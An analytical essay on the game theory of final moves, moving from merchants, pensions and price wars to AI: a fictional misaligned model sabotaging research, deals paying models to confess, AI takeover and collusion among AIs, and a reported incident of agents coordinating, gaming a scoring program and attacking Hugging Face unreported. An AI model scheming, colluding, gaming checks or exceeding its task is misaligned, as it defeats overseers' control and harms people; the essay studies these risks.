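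In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then the largest dark-web market, disappeared with escrow money that press reports put at about $12 million. *The economic functioning of online drugs markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2019) analysed more than 1.5 million sales on dark-web markets. Few buyers complained, and sellers who got bad ratings lost sales and were more likely to leave, so reputation seems to have worked reasonably well among sellers. But the paper found no evidence that Evolution's disappearance drove buyers or sellers out of the trade. Other markets took its place. The theft may partly reflect selection, since people who run illegal markets may be unusually willing to steal, but these operators had run an orderly market for more than a year before they took the money.

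### Giving the last period a future

One remedy is to hold back some pay until after the last chance to cheat. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that police officers and other officials pay a deposit when they join. They would receive interest on it while they worked and get the deposit back as a pension if they retired with a clean record, so they would still have something to lose on their last day.

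The Maghribi agent in the earlier example would gain about 88 dinars by stealing in his final year instead of earning his wage. If d is 0.9, a pension of about 98 dinars, paid a year later unless the merchant catches him stealing, is enough to keep him honest. If the merchant would discover a theft only half the time, the pension has to be twice as large.

Many people could not afford such a deposit, and an employer could be tempted to invent an offence to keep it. Higher pay without a deposit avoids both problems, but it may work mainly by changing who takes the job. Alt and colleagues cite a study of Italian mayors in which most of the improvement that came with higher pay was due to more competent people taking office.

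If deferred pay such as a pension depends on profits in an executive's last few years, it rewards the executive for inflating them. Liu and Liu describe a 2009 study by Peter Kalyta that found profit-inflating accounting before retirement when executives' pensions depended on the firm's performance. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* presents a theoretical model in which pay under the best contract vests faster as retirement approaches, so the executive manipulates performance more in the final years.

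An organisation that outlives its members can also sustain cooperation among them. Jacques Crémer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) showed how this can work even if each member's final year is known in advance. Suppose a firm has five partners, and each year the oldest retires and a new one joins. A partner who works gives up 2 points and produces 1 point for each of the five partners, including himself. Working therefore leaves him 1 point worse off, so nobody would work if the partners interacted for only one year.

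The partners could agree that everyone works except the one about to retire, and that everyone stops working if a younger partner ever shirks. The four who work each get 4 − 2 = 2 points a year, and the oldest gets 4. A partner in his fourth year would gain 1 point by shirking but lose the 4 points he is due in his last year, and younger partners would lose even more. The agreement can survive the oldest partner's shirking because the other four still work.

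A reputation can also restrain someone who is about to leave if it belongs to a firm or party that will outlast them. David Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, pointed out that a retiring owner can sell the firm, and that a buyer will pay more if customers trust it. The owner therefore has reason to treat customers well until the sale. A political party could likewise restrain a governor who can't run again, because voters may blame the party for what the governor does. Besley and Case found that the Democratic party seemed to suffer at the polls after term-limited Democratic governors. But it was these governors whose policies changed in their last term, so concern for the party was not enough to restrain them.

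The sale of a name can also mislead customers. Steven Tadelis's *What's in a Name?* (1999) models a market in which customers can't see that a business has changed hands. Good names have a price, but some of the buyers are always bad sellers, so the money that rewards the retiring owner comes partly from people who will disappoint customers.

### When the organisation is ending too

Suppose the five partners learn that their firm will close for good in ten years. Nobody will work in the tenth year, because there will be no later year in which to punish them, and by backward induction nobody will work in the earlier years either. The arrangement collapses because all the partners now have the same last year. Previously, the firm had no known end, even though each partner would eventually leave.

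The closure would also weaken the other remedies. The partners can't rely on a pension that the firm itself has promised to pay, and nobody will buy the firm's name. The remedies can work only if some person or institution outside the firm outlasts it. A pension, for example, could still restrain the partners if the firm had already put the money into a separate fund whose trustees could find out who had cheated and refuse to pay them.

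### An AI model about to be replaced

AI companies regularly replace their models with newer ones. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the danger from misaligned AIs, describes a fictional model, CoCo-Q. In March 2028 it has automated all the software engineering at a leading AI company. It is misaligned and wants to take power, but knows it would almost certainly fail. It mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages research that might expose its aims. In December the company deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover.

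CoCo-Q's short tenure weakens its reasons to behave well. It will have no later assignments where a good record could help, and the company may not be able to detect careful sabotage before replacing it. It also has little time to gain power. It may have nothing to gain or lose after its replacement if it cares only about what happens to itself, but if it has goals for the wider world, it may try to make a takeover by its successor more likely.

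That would help CoCo-Q only if the successor shared its goals or chose to reward it. Redwood Research doubts either is likely. Training may give the two models different goals, and the company could make this more likely by changing the training data. The successor doesn't exist yet, so it can't agree in advance to reward anyone. CoCo-Q could try to train the successor to share its goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and the company had already failed to train CoCo-Q to share the company's goals.

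Redwood Research therefore proposes that companies offer such a model a deal. The model would stop its sabotage, reveal that it was misaligned, report security weaknesses and help make later models safe. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that would use it to further the model's goals, as long as this did no harm.

The deal has to be better for the model than its alternatives, after allowing for the risk that people won't keep their side. Suppose CoCo-Q values a future devoted entirely to its goals at 100 points and thinks sabotage has a 1 per cent chance of bringing this about. Sabotage is then worth 1 point. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that people will keep their side of the deal, the payment has to be worth more than 5 points. At the same one-in-five chance, a later model with a 30 per cent chance of successful sabotage would need a payment worth more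 than 150 points, which is more than the whole future is worth to it. This is why Redwood Research concentrates on early models. The payment could be much smaller if the model's goals were easy to satisfy, for example if it mainly wanted to improve the lives of some animals.

The foundation would hold most of the money in escrow until people had better tools for checking what the model had done. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records of its actions to make this possible. Like Becker and Stigler's pension, the payment would depend on conduct right up to the end, and it would matter even if the model was no longer in use. A model that cared little about the distant future would need to be paid sooner, so Redwood Research also suggests immediate payments for help that people can verify at once.

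CoCo-Q would still have reason to distrust the offer. It might reveal its misalignment and then forget the negotiation, while the company kept the information. Transformer's article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that developers often test models in invented situations, so a genuine offer could look like another test. In the same article, the law professor Peter Salib points out that a model that reveals its misalignment gives its developers a reason to change it or keep it out of use. A deal would have to compensate the model for that, or at least limit what the company could do with the confession. Paying for confessions is also risky, because a model that expected $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme to create evidence it could sell.

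Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers actually paid. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to a task openly. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. It accepted a deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to take its objection to Fish, who works on model welfare. The result is some evidence that a model may respond to an offer, but not that payment motivates it. CoCo-Q would also have far more to gain by deceiving people than Claude 3 Opus did.

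Even a model that trusted the company would have to consider whether anyone would be left to pay it. If CoCo-R took over, the foundation's money and legal promises would probably be worthless. CoCo-Q gets paid only if humans are still in control, so once it has accepted the deal, it has a reason to help prevent the takeover. But the offer is worth less to CoCo-Q if it thinks humans are likely to lose control whatever it does.

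## What makes a move final

A move is final if neither the party harmed nor anyone else can effectively punish it afterward. A Brazilian mayor's decisions in his second term may not be final in this sense, because although he will not face the voters at the next election, a prosecutor can still charge him after he leaves office. Three different circumstances can remove the fear of punishment, and each can occur without the others, though people often call any such move "the last round".

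A move can be final because the parties plan no further dealings. A tenant on her last day in a flat won't need any more favours from the landlord, but she still has a reason to clean the kitchen if he holds her deposit.

The harmed party may be unable to retaliate. A farmer's only ox, for example, cannot punish him for killing it. He keeps it alive because years of ploughing are worth more to him than the meat.

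A move can be final because the prize is worth more than all future cooperation. A courier who has delivered parcels honestly for years finds one that contains a million dollars. His employer has more work for him and can dismiss him for stealing, but the job is worth far less to him than the money.

Each circumstance needs a different remedy. A deposit restrains the tenant, but would restrain the courier only if it were worth about as much as the parcel's contents. Sending the money in a thousand small parcels would help with the courier, but neither remedy would save the ox once the farmer had bought a tractor.

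### Final towards whom?

A move can be final towards one party but not towards another. Suppose a state would gain 10 points by breaking its treaty with a people who can no longer fight back. If another partner then stopped cooperating for good, the state would lose 2 points in every later year, worth 18 points now at d = 0.9, so it would do better to keep the treaty. If none of its other partners cared, it would do better to break the treaty.

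In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the example of European powers that made treaties with Native American peoples, then drove some of them off the treaty land once they could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the Europeans were, from their own perspective, in the last round of the game. The Europeans still had to deal with one another, but they had no spotless reputation to lose, and whatever penalty they expected for betraying people they saw as foreign did not stop them.

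Outsiders therefore need a reason to punish as well as the power. A Maghribi merchant avoided a cheat because he expected dealing with him to be a bad bargain. A European government that saw a rival break a treaty with a weakened people may have learned little about how the rival would treat an ally with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares do not examine individual treaties, and they acknowledge that Europeans mostly kept some of them. Their example illustrates how a breach can be a final move towards its victim alone, but it doesn't establish how often stronger parties commit such breaches.

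One argument against relying on promises from a young AI is that it might grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and humans could not then punish it for breaking its word. A company breaking its promise to a model is less final. If a company promised to preserve a model and then deleted it, that model could do nothing, but later models might learn of the breach and refuse the company's offers.

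### A prize worth more than the future

A single year with unusually high stakes can lead A to attack even if B plays grim trigger. If the stakes in that year are k times the usual ones, an attack gains 2k points, but the later loss is still 2d/(1 − d), so attacking pays if

k > d/(1 − d)

At d = 0.9, the later loss is 18 points, so A gains by attacking if the stakes are more than nine times normal, even though B survives and retaliates in every later year. This threshold rises as A becomes more patient, to 19 times normal at d = 0.95 and 99 times normal at d = 0.99.

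The example follows *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986), which studies firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. A firm gains more by undercutting its rivals when many customers are buying. In an earlier version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), each firm sees current demand before it sets its price. The punishment for undercutting depends on average future demand, so it does not grow with the boom.

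If two firms share a market equally, one can roughly double its profit by charging slightly less than the other. At d = 0.9, with ordinary demand expected afterwards, undercutting pays if a boom raises profits to more than nine times their usual level. With four firms, just over three times is enough, because the price-cutter takes the customers of three rivals instead of one.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms usually keep cooperating in a boom by lowering their common price just enough to make undercutting unprofitable. They stop cooperating, until demand falls, only if they must choose between the full monopoly price and open competition.

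In a year with ten times the usual stakes, A and B could use the same method by respecting their agreement over nine tenths of the prize and fighting over the rest. Each would get 27 points from the first part and 1 from the second, compared with 10 if they fought over everything. Either could gain 18 points by seizing the nine tenths, but would lose exactly 18 later as a result. This works only if they can divide the prize and if winning the contested tenth does not help the winner take the rest.

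A high-stakes year, unlike a last round, also need not undo cooperation in earlier years. If A and B know they will fight in year 20 and resume cooperation in year 21, each still has something to lose by attacking in year 19. That is no longer true if the winner in year 20 can eliminate the loser.

Evidence from industry supports the theory's milder claim, that prices move against the business cycle, better than its claim that price wars break out in booms. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to price wars among railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, both in periods of high demand. But *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. It did find that prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the theory predicts.

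### When victory is permanent

Patience restrains A as long as B can keep punishing A. When the winner keeps the prize forever, patience can instead encourage A to try to take it.

Suppose two states share a territory that yields 1 point a round, half to each. Either can launch a single strike, which costs it C points once. With probability p it wins the whole territory for ever, and otherwise it loses everything for ever. Peace is worth 0.5/(1 − d) to each state, and striking is worth p/(1 − d) − C. Striking therefore pays if

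p > 0.5 + C(1 − d)

If C is 2, the threshold is 0.70 at d = 0.9 and 0.52 at d = 0.99. At d = 0.9, a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning gets 5 points from peace and 4 from striking. At d = 0.99, it gets 50 from peace and 58 from striking. The state loses C only once, but the prize lasts, so a patient state will accept odds only slightly better than even.

The calculation assumes that:

- the loser can never recover, and no outsider punishes the winner;
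- a war does no damage beyond the cost C;
- each state cares only about its average result and does not mind risk;
- peace would last if neither state struck now, with the territory still divided equally.

The equal division matters because states could bargain for a different one. If only one state had a 60 per cent chance of winning, the other could keep the peace by giving it 60 per cent of the territory. But if each had a 60 per cent chance of winning by striking first, at d = 0.99 each would need at least 58 per cent of the territory to prefer peace, so no division could satisfy both.

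Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, used a different model of conflict to show that parties can waste more resources when they care more about the future. Their model does not allow settlement. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, let the two sides settle on any division. But neither side can commit to disarm, so both must pay for weapons in every round of peace. A decisive war ends that expense, so the two sides fight if the savings on weapons from the next round onwards are worth more than what the war would destroy.

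McBride and Skaperdas tested this with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students could split 100 points a round or gamble on a random draw. The draw took place if either student chose it. Both spent 30 points on arms in the first round, and those who split spent the same in every later round. The gamble destroyed 30 points in its first round, but the winner then received 100 points in every later round and the loser received nothing. The table lists what each student could expect to earn.

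| Chance of another round | Both split | At least one gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 75% | 80 | 155 |

The gamble has the higher expected value when the chance of another round is above one third. Students gambled significantly more often when that chance was 50 or 75 per cent than when it was zero, and 39 of the 72 did so individually at both of the higher chances. Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities at the same university for his prisoner's dilemmas, where a longer expected future led to more cooperation. Unlike the students offered the gamble, his subjects could still punish each other in later rounds.

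The experiment is weaker evidence about why states go to war, because the students chose only once per match and could not negotiate a different split. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the Allies fought on in the Second World War partly to prevent Germany and Japan from ever recovering, but governments also had other reasons to continue.

### When power is about to shift

The prospect of a final move can cause a war before anyone can make that move. Suppose C is still 2, d is still 0.9, and one state is declining while the other is rising. Striking today would give the declining state a 60 per cent chance of winning and be worth 4 points to it, so it would prefer a lasting equal peace worth 5. But next year the rising state will have a weapon that gives it a 95 per cent chance of winning.

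A strike would then be worth 7.5 points to the rising state, so it would demand at least three quarters of the territory in exchange for peace. The remaining quarter would be worth 2.25 points to the declining state today. Even if the rising state also gave up everything the territory produced this year, the declining state would have only 3.25 points. The declining state therefore strikes now, although war leaves each side with an expected 4 points instead of 5.

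The rising state would like to promise that it will always accept half. Both sides would be better off if the declining state could believe this promise. But next year the rising state would gain by breaking it, and no one could enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. McBride and Skaperdas credit James Fearon with first discussing, in 1995, how concerns about future strength can lead to war, and cite a 2006 model by Robert Powell that makes the argument explicit. They note that war in Fearon's model ultimately comes from limits on what one side can transfer to the other. In the example, the rising state can hand over only one year's output before its power grows.

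A smaller shift in power would allow a deal. If the rising state's chance of winning rose to 80 per cent next year, it would settle for 60 per cent of the territory. The declining state could keep the other 40 per cent, this year and afterwards, and do as well as it would by striking. The danger therefore depends on both which side is stronger and how far power shifts before the parties can adjust their bargain.

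### Trade between humans and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies game theory to conflict between humans and misaligned AIs. It treats each side as a single player that can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down or retraining it to have other goals, while an attack by the AI means taking away humans' ability to interfere. The payoffs are those in A and B's table multiplied by a thousand, so a lone attacker gets 5,000 points and each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks.

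Each side has reason to disable the other permanently, since a damaged opponent could recover and strike back. The conflict is therefore a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and both attack. A contract not to attack would not help, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no working court and perhaps no human left to bring a case.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then make small deals that courts can enforce, such as a new vaccine in exchange for some computing power. In their model, each side earns 3 points per deal. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking, and more deals are to come.

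The model leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only increase the number of deals required. But if each deal is worth d times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At d = 0.99, even an endless series is worth only 300 points, so no number of deals would be enough. The problem is less serious because deals could be very frequent, which would bring d closer to 1. If both sides value next year at 90 per cent of this year, 176 evenly spaced deals a year are enough. Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of agreements.

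A more serious difficulty is that the prize may grow with patience too. An AI that defeated humanity could go on using its land, energy and computers for ever. In the strike calculation, suppose peace gives the AI half of everything plus a gain of g points a round from trade. Striking now pays if

p > 0.5 + g + C(1 − d)

With C at 2 and d at 0.99, an AI that gained nothing from trade would attack if its chance of winning were above 0.52. Trade worth 0.3 points a round raises that threshold to 0.82. If trade were worth at least 0.5 points a round, as much as everything humans held, the AI would not attack even if it were certain to win.

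Trade also leaves mutual attack as a second equilibrium. If continued trade is worth 6,000 points to each side and the other payoffs stay the same, an AI should choose trade only if it thinks humans are at least 50 per cent likely to do so too. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely. For example, there was less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. This supports the general idea, but neither community was about to become strong enough to do without the other permanently.

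### When AIs need humans less

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing to offer. The AI's best strategy would then be to seize human resources at once. But they argue that comparative advantage could keep trade worthwhile even if AIs were better than humans at every task. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

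An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might likewise hire people to maintain its computers. Hiring them would free some chips for mathematics if chips were its scarcest resource, and people do not need chips to live. But the AI would do the maintenance itself if energy were its scarcest resource, because people also use energy and do less with it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and leave humans without any.

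Comparative advantage explains why the lawyer gains by hiring the accountant instead of doing the work herself, but it doesn't follow that she gains more this way than she would by taking the accountant's house, which the courts prevent. For trade to be the better option for an AI that could overpower the courts, the gains from trade would have to exceed the value of what it could seize, minus the expected losses from an attack. Human labour could keep some value for a very long time and still fall below that level.

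Cooperation in Salib and Goldstein's model requires a series of deals with no fixed end. If both sides could predict the year when trade with humans would stop being worthwhile, they would also know when the AI would attack. Humans would then have a reason to shut the AI down beforehand, and the AI would have a reason to strike before they did. This is the problem of the declining state, with humans as the side losing power.

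Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs a right to improve themselves. They argue that if humans expected AIs to become much more powerful, human promises to respect the AIs' other rights would be less credible. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely and any comprehensive right to privacy, which AIs could use to hide the development of new capabilities. Such limits could slow the shift in power, but only if humans could enforce them for as long as they mattered.

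A note in the article also mentions that humans could build a system like Russia's Dead Hand, which could launch nuclear weapons even after an enemy had killed the country's leaders. The human system would destroy resources that AIs valued if they took over, so retaliation would not depend on the victims' survival. The system would deter an AI only if the AI could not disable it first, and a false alarm could destroy resources that humans needed too.

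## Would a joint AI takeover be a final move among the AIs?

Suppose AI A and AI B have overpowered humans, and each now holds half of the world's land and energy. If one of them can get rid of the other for good, their agreement faces a final move, and two capable AIs could see this before they started. The argument that they would have trouble keeping such a bargain has six steps:

1. The AIs have conflicting goals, so each would rather control everything than share.
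2. Once they have won, no outside enforcer remains.
3. One AI could then exclude the others for good.
4. Nobody whose opinion matters to that AI would remain to punish it.
5. Reputation therefore cannot secure the division of the gains.
6. AIs that foresee this may decide not to join the takeover.

If the first four statements are true, reputation gives neither AI a reason to hold back. They might still avoid fighting if they had checked each other's design beforehand, or if each could still do the other serious harm. The last step needs an extra assumption, because an AI's decision to join the takeover depends on what it would get by staying out.

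### Copies that want the same thing

More land, energy and computing power would help with almost any large project, so A and B would compete for them, A for its theorems and B for its forests, even if neither AI objects to the other's goal. Companies also train their models differently, and even two models from the same company may end up with different goals.

Copies that share a goal have no such conflict. If B also wants only to prove theorems, and the points in the payoff table stand for land and energy that an AI can use, then each AI cares about the sum of both payoffs. The sum is 6 if both respect the division. It falls to 5 if one attacks, because the attack destroys something, and to 2 if both attack.

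| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 6 | 5 |
| A defects | 5 | 2 |

A now does better by cooperating whatever B does. Even if B attacks, A should give way, because B will use everything it seizes to prove theorems, which is also A's goal. These copies need no courts, reputations or threats to keep the peace. If each of a thousand AIs has one of two goals, they count as only two parties for this purpose.

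The shared goal has to be about the world, not the individual copy. If each of two copies wants to keep itself running, whatever happens to the other, they have different goals, like two people who each want the last seat in a lifeboat.

A might also be unsure whether B shares its goal. Suppose B will cooperate if it does and attack if it doesn't. By cooperating, A gets 6 points instead of 5 if B shares its goal, and 0 instead of 1 if B doesn't. A should therefore cooperate if it thinks there is at least an even chance that B shares its goal. Even copies of the same AI could have reason to check, because their goals may now differ if they have received different instructions or further training.

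Conflicting goals can also be easy to reconcile. If half of the world's energy were worth 4.9 points to A and all of it 5, a 3 per cent risk of losing everything would be enough to deter A from attacking. But an AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible would always have a use for more energy.

### After the courts have gone

After a joint takeover, A and B can't sue each other, because they have overthrown the courts. They may also distrust each other, since each has watched the other deceive people and break the law to get this far. Revolutionaries have often turned on one another after seizing power together, once the law no longer protected those who lost an argument. By contrast, humans making a deal with an AI can write a contract, and they have their own reasons to keep the courts working.

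It is less clear how much A should infer from B's lies to humans. B may lie only to those who can't punish it, much as some European governments broke treaties with peoples who could no longer resist. In that case B might keep its word to A, but only while A remained its equal.

The AIs could also build a new enforcer by jointly designing a third AI that gave weight to both their goals, then handing over all their land and weapons to it. This would work if each could inspect the design well enough to be sure the other hadn't tampered with it. Without such an inspection, the handover would itself be a final move, because each would gain by tampering.

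### Power that survives the victory

The argument depends heavily on whether one AI could exclude the other. When a single strike can win a permanent prize, a patient AI will accept odds only slightly better than even. The two AIs are also unlikely to develop at the same speed. If A became better at designing chips, B could soon be much weaker even if they had divided the land equally.

But if both AIs survive with comparable power, the takeover would be a final move only towards humans. The AIs would still be in a repeated game with each other, where the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation if both are patient enough.

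AIs that saw the danger would therefore try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power, instead of relying on promises. B might control the power stations that A's computers need, while A controlled the factories that make B's spare parts. B might also keep the ability to destroy part of what A would seize. A gets 5 points by seizing everything and 3 by sharing, so the threat of destruction would deter A if B could destroy more than two fifths of what A seized. The threat is credible because B would have nothing left to lose by carrying it out.

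Such arrangements are hard to make and may not last. The AIs would have to set them up while humans could still interfere, or in the confusion of the takeover itself. Afterwards, A could build its own power stations so that it no longer needed B. It could also look for a way to disable B's threat before attacking. The division is safest if A's progress is slow or visible, so that B has time to respond.

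It is not obvious whether a joint takeover would be a final move among the AIs. This is most plausible if one AI controls most of the weapons or computers at the moment of victory, and least plausible if several AIs hold separate territories that they can defend.

### The audience after the takeover

If A eliminates its only rival, it has no future partner whose trust it could lose. A third AI could change this. Suppose A, B and C each hold a third of the world, worth 3 points. If A and C eliminate B and then leave each other alone, they can have 4.5 points each. If they expect to fight each other afterward and end up with 1 point each, C does better to defend B, since B's survival also protects C.

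B is therefore safer if A and C don't trust each other. If A and C have found a way to keep their promises, each gains 1.5 points by eliminating B. Having more AIs doesn't guarantee that the division will hold, because those that can trust one another may combine against the rest.

An AI may also be unsure whether humans are still watching it. A, for example, might suspect that its developers had staged humanity's apparent defeat as a test. That suspicion could restrain A, though only until it became convinced that the victory was real.

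### Joining in spite of the expected betrayal

Suppose the takeover has an even chance of success, and failure leaves both AIs with nothing. Joining is then worth 1.5 points to A if it expects both to respect the division afterwards, but only 0.5 if it expects them to fight. If humans would otherwise shut A down, and staying out is worth nothing, A does better by joining in either case.

Now suppose humans offer A a secure future worth 0.8 points. A will turn this down only if it thinks the division is more than 30 per cent likely to hold. An AI that is certain of a fight would accept anything above 0.5, while an AI that fully trusts its partner would want more than 1.5. The endgame problem therefore lets humans win AIs over with smaller offers, but it doesn't stop a takeover if humans offer the AIs nothing.

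Two AIs with different goals could sensibly ally against humans while expecting to become enemies later. Once they are dividing the world between them, they are in nearly pure conflict, because whatever land one gets, the other can't have. But before the takeover, humans might still stay in control, leaving both AIs with nothing, and both would rather toss a coin for the whole world than accept that. Similarly, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, and their alliance broke down soon after the victory.

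### Informing humans before the end

B could betray A before the takeover succeeds by telling humans about the plan in return for a reward, and the humans would then shut A down. The prosecutor in the prisoner's dilemma offers each suspect a similar deal, and competition authorities do the same when they waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. Even before anyone accepts, such an offer gives A a reason to inform first if it suspects that B might.

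A large conspiracy is especially vulnerable because one informer can expose everyone. If each of 20 AIs independently had a 3 per cent chance of informing, the plan would stay secret only about 54 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent each, that falls to about 12 per cent. But 20 copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so the chance that at least one informs could be closer to the chance that a single AI would.

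Humans have some advantages when they compete with A for B's loyalty. They can promise a reward through legal institutions that already exist, while A can offer B only a share in something that neither yet controls. Not everyone has to agree to the reward. A foundation like the one Redwood Research proposes may be enough for an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy.

It would not be enough for an AI that wanted a large part of the world's energy. A few sympathetic people couldn't grant it territory, or legal rights that later governments couldn't withdraw, so it would probably need a government's support. Governments might refuse or respond too slowly, even if the deal would make everyone safer. The AIs could also mishandle their negotiations with each other, but developers keep making AIs more capable, and human institutions may not improve as quickly.

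People would also have to decide whether to believe an informer. B might falsely accuse A to remove a rival, and A might make the same accusation against B. People could check some kinds of evidence, such as a record of A trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers, or an experiment showing that it knowingly gave a wrong answer. But if the AIs disagreed about whether a complicated technical proposal would leave humans in charge, people might be unable to tell which AI was right.

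Careful conspirators would prefer plans whose danger an informer couldn't explain to people. That weakens the threat of exposure, but it also rules out many simpler plans.

### Why rivals might still side with each other

Some developers might hope to control misaligned AIs by playing them off against one another. If the AIs are as hostile to each other as to humans, people could offer each one a reward for guarding the rest. The main difficulty is that AIs may be able to negotiate with each other far more quickly than with people.

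Suppose humans make B an offer on Monday and return for an answer on Friday, and A and B exchange thousands of messages in between. B can use the human offer to get better terms from A, and A can outbid the humans before they return. B may accept A's terms without feeling any loyalty to A. People with power often behave this way. Oligarchs who dislike each other, for example, may still cooperate to keep the rest of the population from taking a share.

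Colonial history only partly supports this argument. European powers divided up land without consulting the people who lived there. But Britain and France also fought each other repeatedly in North America, and native nations allied with one side or the other, with very different results. Rivalry among stronger powers sometimes gave weaker parties a choice of allies, though it rarely protected them for long.

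Faster negotiation helps A and B reach an agreement, but exchanging more promises doesn't give them a reason to keep it if both would gain by breaking it. Negotiation helps the agreement hold only if they use it to arrange something that outlasts the takeover, such as the bargaining power each will keep.

A more ambitious argument is that highly capable AIs would come to reason alike. A could then treat its own decision as evidence of what B will decide, even if they never communicate. Suppose A assigns probability m to B making the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 3m points to A on average, and attacking is worth m + 5(1 − m). Cooperating is at least as good as attacking if m is at least 5/7 (about 71 per cent).

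If this reasoning is sound and m is high enough, the AIs could keep their bargain even in a final move. But A's choice doesn't cause B's, so under the usual theory A should take B's choice as given and defect. Two AIs could also predict the world very well and still differ in how they make decisions. This kind of cooperation would exclude humans, because an AI couldn't assume that people reason as it does.

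The AIs might not all be equally hostile to humans. Some might care about people to a limited extent, which would make them natural allies of humans and of one another. The others could form an alliance of convenience in response, and the endgame problem would apply mainly to them.

### Making collusion difficult

Twenty AIs that are much cleverer than people, and would all gain by colluding, may well find a way to do it. But they have to know of one another, be able to communicate, remember what they agreed and pursue goals that last beyond the current task. Developers can try to prevent these conditions from being met.

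A developer could instead give a system one limited task, such as checking the design of a bridge, with a fixed amount of time and computing power. The system would keep no memory of the task afterwards. It wouldn't know who had sent the request, whether another AI would read the answer or whether the task was a test. The developer could use different models for different jobs and reward some of them for finding faults in the others' work.

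These restrictions take away what conspirators need to build a reputation with each other. An AI with no lasting identity, no record and no expectation of dealing with the others again is like an eBay seller whose name changes after every sale. Different models are also less likely than copies of one model to make the same decision about whether to inform on the others.

However, these restrictions may lose a company business to competitors that don't impose them, because customers want agents that remember earlier work and can deal with other agents. Restricted systems might also be unable to protect anyone from a more capable, less restricted system built by a careless competitor. The best response is to use the restricted systems quickly to strengthen defences, for example by repairing weaknesses in important software, so that the stronger system has less to gain by attacking. Nobody knows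 whether there would be enough time to do this.

Having AIs watch each other may also be risky. A system that is good at detecting deception has to understand how to deceive, and it may be the first to see a hidden message inviting it to join a conspiracy. The case for limited systems is therefore stronger when they work on bridges or medicines than when their job is to outwit other AIs.

### Agents that found one another

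Developers can also fail to isolate AIs from each other. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate hacking tasks in a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

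METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. These agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring program, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn more about how the program worked, not to take over the world.

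Of 533 agents that had already been using the shared channel for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

No agent alerted humans. METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. This weakens the hope that informers will expose a conspiracy, but nobody had promised the agents a reward. A clear reporting channel and a credible offer might have led some of them to report.

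Several agents also took losses to help the others, agreeing to risky experiments that could ruin their own results but might give the group useful information. Other agents often recruited them near the end of their runs. A purely selfish agent with no time left would have had no reason to help.

Many of these sacrifices were small, though. Some of the volunteers believed that an earlier mistake had already spoiled their scores, and one of them concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent had promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it. When reminded, it reasoned about fairness and the value to the others, and seems to have decided to go ahead. A third agent called off its experiment because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit to the group.

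Although the agents were very willing to cooperate, they did not automatically trust one another, and they found that they needed lasting identities. They sometimes disrupted one another's work, and one accidentally posted a message under another's name. Some then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys so that others could tell who had sent them.

The incident is weak evidence about whether A and B would keep their bargain. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This training could explain much of what they did, but METR did not investigate it.

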